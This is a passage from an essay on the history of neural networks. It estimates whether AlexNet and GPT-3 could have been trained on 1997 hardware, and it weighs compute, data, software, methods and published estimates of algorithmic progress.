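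Language models have since acquired a great deal of knowledge from text without anyone encoding it by hand. So Hanson was right that knowledge was a separate bottleneck, but overcoming it took enormous amounts of computing.

### What the fastest computer could have done

ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, is a good test of Hanson's question. In June of that year it solved equations at 1.07 trillion FLOP/s, about the same speed as Krizhevsky's two graphics cards in training. Dividing each network's training compute by that speed gives:

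- AlexNet: 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five days.
- GPT-3: 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9,000 years.

A machine that existed 15 years earlier could therefore have trained AlexNet. The five-day estimate is optimistic, because many parallel machines of the period were much less efficient at training networks than at solving equations. At a tenth of the benchmark speed, training would have taken seven weeks, which is still feasible. No plausible improvement in programming would have made it feasible to train GPT-3. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that image recognition had to wait until 2012 for fast enough hardware, but very weak against the same kind of claim about large language models.

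Developing AlexNet took many training runs. Hsu reports that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. A year is long enough for about 65 runs of five to six days each. The same amount of training would have taken up most of ASCI Red's time for a year, and Sandia, which needed the machine for its weapons simulations, was not likely to lend it to graduate students for that. On a 1997 PC, a single run would have taken about a century.

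### What else was missing

Data would have been the next problem. A national laboratory could have stored 1.2 million images of AlexNet's size, which take up about 180 gigabytes uncompressed, or 280 CD-ROMs. Finding and labelling them would have been harder. At the rate Li estimated, 18 years for 14 million pictures, a large team of students would have needed about a year and a half for 1.2 million. But Li found her candidate images through Google's image search, and neither that nor Mechanical Turk existed in 1997. Somebody would have had to scan photographs or buy them from picture agencies, which looks possible but expensive.

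Software mattered too. A graphics card can train networks quickly because it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, but until the 2000s programmers had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, which lets ordinary programs use its cards. Few people wanted it at first, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. Hinton's group used it for speech recognition in 2009, and Krizhevsky had already written a CUDA program for convolutional networks before he turned to ImageNet, for which he had to extend the program to two cards.

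The missing methods were easier to supply than the missing data and computing power. AlexNet used rectified linear units in every hidden layer to speed up training. It used dropout to prevent overfitting in the large upper layers, which held most of its 60 million parameters. Otherwise AlexNet was much like LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had a thousand times as many parameters as the one he described in 1998.

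The remaining factor is the belief that larger networks and datasets would bring better results. Li recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea too far. Sutskever believed that networks would improve with more data, and he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. This belief was not entirely new. Cortes and colleagues had predicted the benefit of more training digits in 1993, and Ellis and Morgan had enlarged networks and speech data together in 1999. But both groups worked within a narrow range of sizes, and neither had evidence that making a network a thousand times larger would justify the proportional increase in cost.

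This scepticism was partly a result of slow computers, because people who could not afford large experiments had no way to find out that they would work. But Li's colleagues doubted her in 2007, when a determined group could already have afforded such an experiment, so scepticism by itself probably delayed the field by a few years.

### Better algorithms or more scale

Karpathy's modern methods helped even a tiny network, so better algorithms might also have closed some of the gap in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a direct measurement for images, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that researchers in 2019 could match AlexNet with a 44th of its training compute. At that efficiency, the work would have taken a little over two years on a 1997 PC instead of a century. Thirty such PCs could have done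 it in a month if coordinating them had caused no delays. So a university department with the methods of 2019 and the pictures of ImageNet might have matched AlexNet in 1997 without a supercomputer.

Language models show larger gains. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of models and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. They concluded that growth in compute had probably contributed more than algorithms, since compute rose about ten-million-fold over a similar period.

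Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the factor of 22,000. They took small Transformers with up to 29 million parameters, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains over an older design multiply to 21.7, but a network with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient, because their effects partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a factor of 100.

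The rest seems to depend on scale. The older design was the LSTM, the recurrent network that most language researchers used before the Transformer. Suppose that the loss above its lowest possible value falls as A / C^α for the LSTM and B / C^β for the Transformer, where C is the training compute. If the Transformer's exponent β is larger, the factor by which it saves compute is:

saving = (A / B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

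The saving grows with compute, C, so the same invention helps more on a bigger computer. If α were three quarters of β, the saving would grow tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a high loss and 1/29 to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023, and found a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Correcting an earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which had made models too large for the amount of text they trained on, accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

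The extrapolation spans six orders of magnitude from experiments that began at around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a small error in either scaling exponent makes a large difference to the result. Researchers might also find settings that make large LSTMs work better, since they have spent far less effort on scaling them than on scaling Transformers. Ho and colleagues used a different method and estimated the Transformer's advantage at about sevenfold in an early version of their study, though Gundlach and colleagues quote 60-fold from the same work. The direction of the result seems more secure than the figure of 3,360.

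If small datasets and slow computers did hold neural networks back, the Transformer would have been of little use to a 1990s group with a Sun workstation. Karpathy tried a miniature Transformer for images, with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 convolutional network, and could not get it to perform as well. Slow computers would also have hidden the value of such an invention. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some methods are slightly harmful in small experiments and useful only in large ones, so a researcher with a small machine would have had good reason to discard them.

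This also makes it hard to give a single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of growing models can seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Davidson thinks the problem is small for AI companies, which probably compare each model with one from a few months before. The problem could be very large over the decades since 1989.

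Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher for the last few years than for 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from different tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. By combining this scale with estimates of training compute, Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year by tracking the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that this result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute for their capabilities that later models could easily match them with less. That seems a good reason to prefer the sixfold figure, at least for progress among leading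 models.

If algorithms contribute a sixfold gain a year and compute a fivefold gain, algorithms would account for slightly more than half of recent progress. Between 2012 and 2023 their share was between a third and two fifths, depending on whether one uses the total from Ho and colleagues or Gundlach and colleagues. Kaplan went further, writing in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he gave this as the reason most of that year's Claude models needed so little compute. According to IT之家, his colleague McCandlish expects AI systems that do research on algorithms to speed up algorithmic progress further, even if training runs stop growing much.

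Kaplan's claim is plausible for Anthropic, whose training runs grew less than outsiders had assumed. But computing power still matters because, as Tadepalli points out, researchers without it cannot tell which of their ideas work. In 1989, having only one workstation limited both the size of the network and the number of ideas researchers could test.

The recent rates of algorithmic improvement would also lower the ASCI Red estimate, which assumed the GPT-3 recipe of 2020. Threefold improvement a year from 2020 to 2026 would cut it from 9,000 years to about 13, and sixfold improvement a year would cut it to ten weeks. The ten-week estimate is hard to believe, because some of the gains since 2020 come from training on text that larger models wrote, and no larger models existed in 1997. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, other gains would have shrunk or disappeared on a machine that slow.
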